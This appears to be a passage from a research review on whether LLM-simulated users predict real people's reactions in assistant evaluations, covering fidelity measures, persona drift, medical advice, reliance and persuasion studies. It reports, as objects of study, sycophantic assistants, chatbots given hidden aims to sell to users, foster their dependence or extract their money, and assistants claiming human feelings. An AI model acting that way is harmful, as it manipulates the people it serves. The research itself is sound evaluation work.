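Across all ages, the real success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. This gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It also grew with age, from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

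The results for Indian participants show why a tester needs both measures. The simulated success rate was only 3.8 points too high for this group, but the simulation's calibration error was as large as it was for AAVE speakers of the same age. The simulation was too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the overall success rate.

The study doesn't show why the assistant did worse with AAVE speakers. They were all Black and the speakers of Standard American English were all White, so the effects of dialect can't be separated from those of other differences between the groups. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite, but with AAVE speakers the assistant more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong replacement. It did this in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE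 speakers, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% with simulated customers.

These errors could also affect rankings. Suppose one assistant understands AAVE much better than another but is slightly worse with Standard American English. A test with simulated customers who write only in Standard American English would rank the second higher, even if the first was better for customers as a whole. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one assistant, so they could not check whether this happens. Dou and colleagues recruited people only in the United States, Britain and Australia, and Kirk and colleagues compared rankings for all their participants combined. A company that serves a varied public should therefore check the ranking separately for each large group of its users, especially groups whose simulated success rate differs most from the real one.

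## Do simulated users react to a change in the assistant as people do?

Developers often use simulated users to test whether a new version of an assistant is better than the old one. This works only if simulated users respond to the change as people would. Some roughly do, but others ignore changes that matter to people or react strongly to changes that people hardly notice. A developer can't tell which kind a simulated user is by checking how closely it resembles people who used the old version.

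### Level fidelity and effect fidelity

Suppose a shop shortens its chatbot's answers and wants to know how many customers will still ask for a human agent. It tries two simulated users.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Simulated user A | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Simulated user B | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

With the old version, simulated user A has perfect level fidelity, because it asks for a human exactly as often as people do. But it has no effect fidelity, so the shop would conclude that shorter answers make no difference. Simulated user B asks for a human far too often but shows the same improvement as people do. B is therefore better for comparing the two versions but worse for deciding how many human agents to hire. Before the launch, however, the shop has human data only for the old version, so it can check only level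 fidelity, and A would pass that check while B would fail.

Simulated users that matched people exactly with both versions of the assistant would also get the effect right, since the effect is the difference between the two rates. Approximate matches don't guarantee this, because if each simulated rate is within 5 points of the real one, the estimated effect could still be off by up to 10 points, which is as large as the effect in this example.

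B's effect fidelity also depends on whether the shop measures change in absolute or relative terms. Requests fell by 10 points for both B and people, but this halved people's requests and cut B's by only a fifth.

### Pushing back against the assistant

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Xindi Huang measured effect fidelity for one kind of reaction. Huang searched WildChat, a public collection of real chats, for replies in which the assistant either challenged or explicitly endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. WildChat also records what each person wrote next. Huang gave a model the same conversation up to that point, and the model either wrote the user's next message or indicated that the user would not reply.

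Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages, with their source hidden. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulated user in the study, pushed back 27.1% of the time after both challenges and endorsements.

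Huang summarises the difference as the stance gap, *D*:

*D* = (simulated rate after challenges − simulated rate after endorsements) − (real rate after challenges − real rate after endorsements)

For Luna, *D* is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or about −12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −17 to −8. A negative *D* means that the simulated user changes its behaviour less than people do. If a simulated user pushes back 10 percentage points more often than people do in both situations, the two errors cancel and *D* is zero.

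| Simulated user | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Change (points) | People's change in the same conversations | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | 12.3 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 | −5 |

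Like simulated user B, Sonnet and Opus push back far too often, but they do so more after a challenge. The results for the three Claude models come from only about 200 conversations, and Haiku's could not be distinguished from Luna's or from people's. The result also changes if we compare ratios, because all five models then reacted less than people did. People pushed back 2.3 to 2.5 times as often after a challenge as after an endorsement, compared with 1.9 times for Haiku, 1.8 for Opus, 1.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Sol.

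Luna did respond to challenges, but in a different way. It wrote that the assistant had misunderstood its request, often starting with "I meant", after 21.2% of challenges and 3.5% of endorsements. People did this after 5.7% of challenges and 2.8% of endorsements. Under Huang's rules, these messages did not count as pushback, but in a sample of 40, about half insisted on the original request in different words. Luna's failure therefore depends partly on where one draws the line between disagreeing and rephrasing. If between 30% and 50% of such messages are really pushback, *D* shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them are, it disappears.

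Huang also showed Luna how real users had replied in three similar situations. Luna's pushback rate fell to about 24%, closer to the human level, but it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements.

### A user who disputes its own opinion

To find out what Luna was reacting to, Huang had a model judge whether the assistant's position was correct in each conversation.

| What the assistant did | People who pushed back | Luna |
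|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct opinion | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect opinion | 12.2% | 58.1% |

People reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. Luna objected most often when the assistant endorsed a false opinion that Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite delay comes from the choice of coordinates and that the argument fails. Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10 of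 20 such conversations, and none of the real users did.

This also explains why Luna's overall rates were equal. Luna pushed back slightly more after a challenge when the assistant was right, and more after an endorsement when the assistant was wrong, so the differences cancelled out. Sol showed a similar pattern, while Sonnet and Opus reacted to both disagreement and errors. Huang compares Luna to an expert who cannot stop checking facts, although instructions limiting what Luna could know only partly changed its behaviour.

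Nobody randomly assigned users to be challenged or endorsed. Huang found the two kinds of conversation by different search methods, and they differ in topic and length, so Luna may have reacted to something other than the assistant's stance. In the largest batch that Huang selected by a single method, *D* was −8 points and its confidence interval reached zero. Models supplied all the labels, and there were no human labels to check whether they followed the study's own rules. When Huang tried two other models as judges on 100 conversations, *D* was negative with one and +2 points with the other.

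All the conversations came from WildChat, and the main comparison leaves out people who stopped replying. In a random sample of 300 conversations that included them, *D* was −17 points. The exact size of the stance gap is therefore uncertain. The evidence that Luna tends to dispute errors is stronger, because the differences are much larger and remain when "I meant" messages count as disagreement.

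### What this means for sycophancy tests

Many sycophancy tests examine whether an assistant abandons a correct position when the user disagrees. When the assistant correctly challenged a false belief, Luna pushed back about as often as people did, so it would apply roughly the right amount of pressure. But if the assistant gives in, Luna often points out the mistake, while a real user who has just won the argument rarely objects. Luna thus gives the assistant a chance to recover that most real users wouldn't, which could make the assistant look less sycophantic in a long conversation. Huang concludes that such a user mainly tests whether an assistant can check facts, not whether it can hold its position against someone who disagrees.

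Test designers can prevent this by telling the simulated user to defend the false belief whatever happens, as Tang and colleagues did in their 25-turn test. But a simulated user that never concedes cannot show effect fidelity, because it resists a patient explanation as much as a rude one. Such a test can show which assistant holds out longest, but not which way of disagreeing would persuade a real person.

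### One persona, two people

When the assistant changes, a simulated user can also become a different person, which Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe as user drift. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man becomes an athlete when he talks to a technical health coach, because people who discuss exercise in technical terms in the model's training text are often serious athletes. In an experiment with people, the coach's style would not affect whether a participant was already an athlete.

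The persona for Callum, the invented 15-year-old who wants to lose weight, does not mention whether he has ever had an eating disorder. If a cautious chatbot asks about it and a careless one doesn't, the model playing him may give him such a history only with the cautious chatbot. The cautious chatbot would then face a more vulnerable user and might look more dangerous than the careless one.

In symbols, let *Y* be the result being measured, *a* the assistant, *L* the traits stated in the persona, and *x* a full description of a person. In a randomised experiment with people, the expected result is an average over every kind of person, weighted by how common each is among those who fit the persona:

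E[*Y*(*a*) | *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *a*, *x*, *L*] × P(*x* | *L*)

With simulated users, the weights also depend on the assistant:

E[*Y* | *a*, *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *a*, *x*, *L*] × P(*x* | *a*, *L*)

A comparison of two assistants is therefore also a comparison of two groups of users. Lin and colleagues show that correcting the error would take a simple subtraction:

true effect = observed effect − selection bias

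Selection bias is how much the results would differ if the same assistant served both groups of users, averaged over the two assistants. In the earlier example, two equally safe assistants seemed to fail 8% and 4% of users, and selection bias accounted for the entire 4-point difference. It could also hide a real difference between assistants.

### Detecting and repairing drift

Lin and colleagues check for drift by comparing simulated users' answers about traits such as race. They took this check from epidemiology, where a negative control outcome is one that a treatment cannot affect.

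The measure of drift is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups in the share of users giving each answer. Suppose 50% of users say they are Democrats, 20% Republicans and 30% independents after talking to one assistant, compared with 30%, 35% and 35% after talking to the other. The differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, so the distance is half of 40 points, or 0.2. A fifth of one group would have to change their answers for the two groups to match. A tester can estimate how much of the distance is due to chance by running the same assistant twice.

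Choosing a good negative control is hard. A simulated user's race may stay constant while its taste in films changes, so a question about race may miss drift. A question closer to the subject is more likely to reveal drift, but the assistant may really influence the answer. The simulated user may also invent an answer that had no bearing on its earlier messages.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In one, simulated people read a leading statement about immigration and answered a survey question. In the other two, they discussed a book or a film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it. The personas specified only age and sex. The negative controls differed substantially between conditions for most models, but barely differed for two of the weaker models in the film discussions.

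To reduce drift, the researchers fill in the persona step by step:

1. Run the conversations under both conditions, and ask the simulated user about a missing trait, such as religion or favourite film genre.
2. Pick one answer at random from all the conversations with that persona.
3. Add it to the persona for both conditions and start the conversations again.
4. Repeat until the negative controls nearly match.

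Choosing from both sides keeps the new persona from always resembling the users who met one particular assistant.

In the survey, drift fell over successive rounds. With books and films, it fell clearly for Gemma 4 31B but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased drift in several models at first, while adding religion and answers to questions about the subject usually reduced it. A long list of demographic details can therefore make a comparison less reliable.

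The estimated effects changed in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. But Lin and colleagues did not run the same experiments with people, so even the settled estimates could be wrong. They also found signs that models that remember their personas better are more prone to drift. If that holds more widely, better models alone will not solve the problem.

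### Personas that give away the ending

The opposite of drift is building into the persona something that the assistant should be able to change. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, examine the common practice of having a model describe the user in a finished conversation and then basing a simulated user on that description. If the real user grew angry because the assistant was useless, the model may describe them as "easily frustrated". The simulated user will then tend to get angry even with a much better assistant.

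They illustrate this with an assistant that can recommend either of two products. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something. Developers label each recorded customer as a buyer or a non-buyer and create simulated customers with those labels in the same proportions. A new assistant always recommends the better product, which would raise real sales to 80%. But half the simulated customers still carry the non-buyer label, so simulated sales stay at 50%.

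Developers can avoid this by describing what the user was like before the conversation and how they tend to react. For example, Callum's persona describes him as someone who gets annoyed when anyone suggests talking to his parents, so a chatbot that finds another way to help doesn't annoy him.

Simulated users trained on such descriptions can also react too much. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained them on conversations between real shoppers and nine shoe-shop assistants, then tested them with four unfamiliar assistants. Real shoppers wrote an average of 12.0 words per message to a long-winded expert and 11.7 to a very terse assistant, while the standard simulated shoppers wrote 8.8 and 25.4. The simulated shoppers expressed negative feelings in 18.0% of cases with the expert and 26.8% with the terse assistant, compared with 13.4% and 11.9% for real shoppers. A developer relying on the simulation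 would have concluded that the terse style annoyed customers, although real shoppers were slightly happier with it.

Chen found a similar overreaction among the simulated parents in the matchmaking study. After a neutral question, 4.7% of them considered a purchase, close to the 3.5% of real parents who did. After a sales pitch, the share was about 71 points higher for simulated parents and about 42 points higher for real ones. The agent chose when to pitch, so neither difference isolates the effect of pitching, but the real and simulated parents were replying to the same conversations.

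### A deliberately bad shop assistant

Random assignment allows a cleaner test. In *ConvApparel*, a 2026 study at Google, Meshi, Balog and colleagues paid 897 people to shop with a chatbot as if buying clothes for themselves. They randomly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad recommender, which misread keywords, added irrelevant trivia and used a degraded search system. Participants reported frustration 6% of the time with the good recommender and 16% with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 38% to 23%.

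The researchers built three kinds of simulated shopper. One had only written instructions, another saw three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was a model trained on real conversations. In the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good recommender, and the simulated shoppers then talked to the bad one.

The simulated shopper with only written instructions hardly adapted, although its instructions said it could leave if annoyed. In their summary of the research, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient". The other two became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. They had apparently learned something from real conversations about how shoppers react, even to a kind of assistant that those conversations didn't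 include.

The study provides less evidence on whether the simulated shoppers reacted by the right amount. Its statistical tests compare them with people who used the bad recommender, so the tests measure level fidelity in a new situation rather than the change from the good recommender to the bad one. On these tests, the shopper with examples was closer to people than the instructed shopper on 10 of 11 measures, and the trained shopper was closer than the instructed one on nine. Unexpectedly, the trained shopper that had never met the bad recommender matched people better on eight measures than one trained on conversations with both recommenders, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

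A model judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. Meshi and colleagues checked this model against human participants and found that its ratings showed a larger difference between the recommenders than the participants' own reports did, so its ratings of simulated shoppers cannot be compared directly with the rise from 6% to 16% among people. The researchers also tested only one bad recommender, and its faults were much more obvious than the changes most developers want to evaluate.

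All three simulated shoppers were still easy to tell from people. A program trained to do this gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A simulated user can therefore react in the right direction without sounding like a person.

### Why realism is weak evidence

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the opposite case, in which simulated people look realistic but give the wrong treatment effects. They used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The organisers randomly assigned people to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations, or to no intervention. They then measured people's beliefs, support for climate policies and how many trees they earned by doing a task.

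Three small language models predicted these results from each participant's profile. Their average error for individual people was between 24.3 and 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 points of two standard statistical models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of how much an intervention changed the results were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models. Across countries, the accuracy of individual predictions was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with the accuracy of the estimated effects.

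In Li and Ji's study, a developer who chose the prompt that best predicted individual answers would have got less accurate estimates of effects. Showing the models answers from six similar people made individual predictions more accurate overall for all three models, but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about trees, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the models to reason about each person's values first reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but did not consistently improve individual predictions.

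Part of the reason is that the models linked opinions and actions too closely. Belief in climate change correlated with planting trees at only 0.11 among people, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's predictions. A simulated user in a safety test could have the same fault. If Ruth says that the warning about bleeding has convinced her, the model will probably have her avoid the ibuprofen, while a real patient might agree and take it anyway.

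Li and Ji found a similar mismatch in two more climate experiments, but all three used questionnaires rather than conversations, and the models were small and are now old. The simulations were also not very accurate, with an average error of about 25 points, so the results do not show that a much more accurate simulation would get effects wrong. In PRISM-X, by contrast, simulated twins ranked four models in the same order as people did. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects only to decide which ideas to test on people, unless researchers have checked the effects against real experiments.

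Standard checks can give higher scores to simulated users that fail to react to a change in the assistant. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told some simulated users to approve an assistant's work even when it was broken. VISTA, an existing set of checks on whether users stay consistent with their instructions and profiles, nearly always scored these users higher than normal ones.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a more direct measure. They calculate how much more often users respond negatively after the assistant makes an error, then compare the increase for simulated users with the increase for people. But their scoring formula is lenient:

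score = 100 × (1 − |simulated increase − real increase| / 2)

If negative responses rose by 30 percentage points among people and not at all among simulated users, the simulated users would still score 85 out of 100.

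## Can simulated users predict harm to the person using the assistant?

In most of the tests described so far, testers can see the result in a place such as a database or the assistant's replies, but they usually can't see harm to the user. If an assistant tells Ruth that a tablet or two will be all right, the transcript shows bad advice, but the harm depends on whether a real patient believes it, takes the tablets and bleeds. A simulated user can write that it is taking a tablet, but this is only a prediction of what a person would do.

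Some harm also takes time to appear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers contacted people again a month after GPT-4o had tried to change their political opinions, and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Researchers can't follow up with a simulated user in this way, because it doesn't live through the month after the conversation.

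Testers can avoid the problem by measuring only what the assistant tries to do. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a benchmark of persuasion on harmful topics, scores whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user, regardless of what that user ends up believing. These scores can support claims about the assistant's behavior, but a claim that it harms people also needs evidence of how its words affect them.

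### Medical advice at home

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the right course of action from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose an option and named the conditions they had considered, and they got credit if at least one was on the doctors' list.

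The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group contributed 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three assistants and later had a language model play the patient.

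| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the assistants | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the assistants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an assistant were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at somewhat under half. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

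### Where the conversations broke down

People often left out symptoms that the assistant needed. The assistants named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added more later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

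Small omissions by participants could greatly change GPT-4o's advice. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People also failed to take up good suggestions. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but barely a third of people's final answers included one. On average, the assistants suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the assistant's suggestions at random.

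### The same trial with simulated patients

For the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient. Its instructions were to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It held ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant, or 300 in all.

The simulation predicted a little over half of the drop seen with people in naming a relevant condition, since simulated patients named one much less often than the assistants did alone. It did not predict the drop in choosing a course of action. Simulated patients did as well at this as the assistants alone, while people did much worse.

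The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A tester would have concluded that each assistant was completely safe for some problems and useless for others.

To check whether the simulation at least showed which scenarios were harder for people, the researchers plotted people's success in each scenario against that of simulated patients and fitted a line for each assistant. A slope of 1 would mean that people's success rose by one point for every point of simulated success, and a slope of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the course of action.

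These slopes are imprecise because each is based on ten scenarios. One of the −0.01 slopes has a margin of error of ±0.51. Scores of 0% and 100% also flatten the line, so the slopes for the course of action would have been shallow even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios correctly. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a developer could have used the simulated patients to find the scenarios in which people would fail.

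GPT-4o's extensive medical knowledge is a likely reason. The model named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it received the scenarios directly, and an instruction to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove it. As a simulated patient, it probably mentioned the symptoms that mattered and picked out the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues did not trace the simulated patients' failures as they did for the human participants, so this explanation is a guess.

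The same knowledge makes it hard to simulate a control group. To conclude that an assistant harms people, a tester needs to know how they would have done without it. A simulated patient without the assistant would be GPT-4o answering medical questions, which is very different from a worried person using a search engine.

The participants were not actually ill, so the trial doesn't show how people behave when they are in pain or frightened. The assistants and the simulated patient date from 2024, and the researchers tried only one plain set of instructions for the simulated patient. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer simulated patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people playing patients with breathing problems. The models reproduced the medical content fairly closely but differed in style and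 expressed more negative emotion. But the study measured how closely the models resembled people, and a simulated patient who describes every symptom accurately may not predict what happens when real people leave symptoms out or describe them wrongly.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

People can also be harmed by trusting an answer they should have checked. In Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and others, 50 people saw questions with the first few words of an AI's answer, which sounded certain, fairly certain or unsure. They chose whether to rely on the rest of the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 6% to 15% when it sounded unsure, depending on the question's subject.

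In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked seven language models the same 90 questions. One model always looked up the answer. Another, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on the AI at least 66% of the time in every subject, even when the AI sounded unsure.

Wang and Hu then examined whether the models trusted the AI more in some subjects than others, as people did. People's trust differed between two subjects by 4.6 percentage points on average, so assuming no difference would give an average error of 4.6 points. The best model, Mistral Small, was wrong by 8.3 points, so using it was worse than assuming no difference.

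Repeating the human study would have given an error of about 3.5 points. Wang and Hu calculated this figure from the chance variation expected in samples of the original size, treating every decision as independent, and did not recruit new participants. A simulated user that matched people's true rates would still have had an error of about 2.5 points, because the original results contain chance variation too. Assuming no difference would have given an error only about two points larger, so the original data could show only a small benefit from even a perfect simulated user on this question.

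The models did better at predicting the effect of how certain the AI sounded, which was larger. People's reliance was an average of 77 points higher when the AI sounded certain than when it sounded unsure. Mistral Small's was 32 points higher, and it changed in the right direction in all five subjects. A tester using Mistral Small would have correctly learned that people rely more on confident answers, but would have underestimated the danger of false confidence by more than half.

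Adding personas improved Phi 3.5 mini's level fidelity but worsened its effect fidelity. When the model received descriptions of people with different habits, such as checking answers, the average error in its reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

All seven models date from 2024 and are fairly small, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numerical weights a model learns). None was a frontier model, so the study is weak evidence about what the best current models would do.

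### Changing people's minds

Studies of persuasion have used newer models. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income. Participants answered on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and answered again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant.

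When the models knew a participant's original view, five of the six showed no clear overall lean, though they missed the individual's final view by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points. When the models had to infer the original view from details such as age, education and personality, none reproduced people's original or final views. Ruth's persona includes her age and her sore back, but a tester who wants to know whether a warning will persuade her should also specify how firmly she believes that ibuprofen is safe.

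*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people using online debates in which the person who started the discussion had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Even when they started with the right views, the models changed their minds more often than people did, but usually by less. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were unrelated to people's. Compared with people, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A tester relying on them might worry more about a chatbot that cites experts than about one that plays on fear.

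Neither study involved a conversation with an assistant. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people, usually for four turns, and asked them after each message how strongly they agreed with a claim. About half the people barely changed their answers, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then went partly back.

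The researchers also tested simulated users against a deliberately useless persuader, which just repeated that the claim was true or false. It moved an ordinary simulated user an average of 7.6 points further than GPT-5 did on a 100-point scale. In one conversation, the simulated user's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92%. Among six persuaders ranked by their effect on this simulated user, the useless one came second, ahead of four leading models.

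Moore and colleagues built another simulated user that stores its beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them by fixed rules. Its beliefs changed less in response to the useless persuader than to GPT-5, and it ranked the useless persuader last of the six persuaders. The researchers tested this persuader only on simulated users, so they had to assume it would fail with people, which seems safe to assume.

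A more conventional check would have missed the problem. The researchers replayed conversations about one claim and compared the simulated users' beliefs with those of people who had started with similar views. The average error was 14.5 points for the ordinary simulated user and 14.3 for the one with fixed rules, compared with 15.1 for predicting one person's beliefs from another's. By this measure, the ordinary simulated user looked as accurate as a real person, even though repeating a claim could completely change its belief.

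Many developers check even less than this. *Ask or Answer* (2026) tests responses to health misinformation. Its annotators rated whether simulated users kept to their assigned levels of health knowledge and commitment to a false belief. This is closer to verification than validation, because a simulated user can follow its profile and still be much easier to convince than a real person with the same profile.

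### Reading the conversation instead

A model might also predict harm by reading a real person's conversation and estimating its effect, instead of playing the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the person dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

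Four models read the conversations and predicted the second rating from the first. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, and the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. This is better than guessing, but the models could read what the real person wrote, which isn't possible in a simulated test.

Shen and colleagues also tried existing methods for detecting manipulation. Most of the methods' scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, and the highest correlation was 0.14. These methods may still be good at spotting manipulative language, but a judge that counts manipulative tactics in simulated conversations does not measure how much those tactics would influence people.

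People's susceptibility to persuasion by a chatbot also depends on what they know about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants an interactive lesson in how language models learn and showed the others a video about the history of AI. All the participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. In one scenario, adapted from an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, it tried to get money from them. Across the three scenarios, the lesson cut the odds of persuasion by 42%. A language model playing the user can draw on a good deal of information about how such models work, so it may not react as someone without that knowledge would.

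### Depending on the assistant

An assistant can help someone with a task but leave them less able to cope alone later. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, then similar puzzles without it. Those who had explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone (correlation 0.36), and those who had asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22).

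People also tended to do better alone when the assistant had explained the position on the board (0.23) and worse when it had given them the next move (−0.24). These correlations don't prove that any of these habits caused the difference. A tester could count how often an assistant gives moves to simulated users, but would need real people to find out whether this leaves them less able to play alone.

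Emotional dependence is harder to measure. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, a participant told a chatbot about being lonely, and the chatbot might have a hidden aim of encouraging dependence. The researchers measured whether the participant came to believe more strongly that AI can provide emotional support, which doesn't show whether someone would see less of their friends after months of use.

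### Human-like behaviour

The most encouraging result comes from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often assistants behave as if they were human, for example by claiming to have feelings or a childhood. Such behaviour can lead people to trust assistants too much or become attached to them. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants. Three judge models then looked for 13 kinds of human-like behaviour, and a fourteenth, the use of words such as "I" and "my", was counted directly.

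All four assistants behaved similarly, and all expressed empathy and approval especially often. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The researchers repeated parts of the test with other models playing the user, and with a needy and a sceptical persona. This changed the exact rates but not the order of the four broad categories of behaviour.

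They then prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to create one very human-like version and one much less human-like version, and confirmed the difference with their simulated test. Next, 1,101 people each talked to one of the two versions, chosen at random. Those who got the human-like version rated it as more human, with an average of 4 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the other version. They also used more human terms when writing about it in their own words.

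The simulated test therefore predicted which version people would see as more human. But the researchers made the two versions as different as they could, so the result doesn't show that the test could distinguish between two ordinary assistants. They also measured perceptions after 10 to 20 minutes of conversation and did not test whether people became attached or trusted bad advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues probably succeeded partly because they used the simulated user only to draw out the assistant's behaviour, and relied on real people for evidence of how that behaviour affects them. A similar approach to medical advice might combine simulated conversations with an experiment on how often real people take up a correct suggestion, which in the Oxford trial was roughly half the time. The simulated patients would still have to leave out the symptoms that real people leave out, or the assistant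 would make correct suggestions more often than it does with real patients.

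## How well do simulated people in distress represent real ones?

Someone with suicidal thoughts may hint at them, deny them when asked, or mention them only after a long conversation about something else. A chatbot that responds well to a plain statement of such thoughts can still miss a hint, so a test needs simulated users who hide things as real people do. Developers have put a lot of work into simulating people in distress, but their evidence that the simulations are realistic is mostly clinicians' opinions.

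### Why real people are hard to study

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intentions to ChatGPT. *VERA-MH* cites this figure to show why testing is urgent. Healthy volunteers could stand in for people who are too vulnerable to experiment on, but *VERA-MH* rejects this option because it raises ethical questions, costs too much and can't be automated.

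*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a bad conversation does not really affect an actor, so role-play cannot reveal whether a chatbot would drive a patient to relapse or attempt suicide. The same objection applies to the paper's own simulated patients.

Records of real people in crisis are also hard to collect. Their conversations are extremely private. Someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to give informed consent, and people who have died cannot give it. Research on minors usually needs a parent's permission, but teenagers often avoid telling a professional about self-harm because they fear their parents will find out.

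### Building a person in distress

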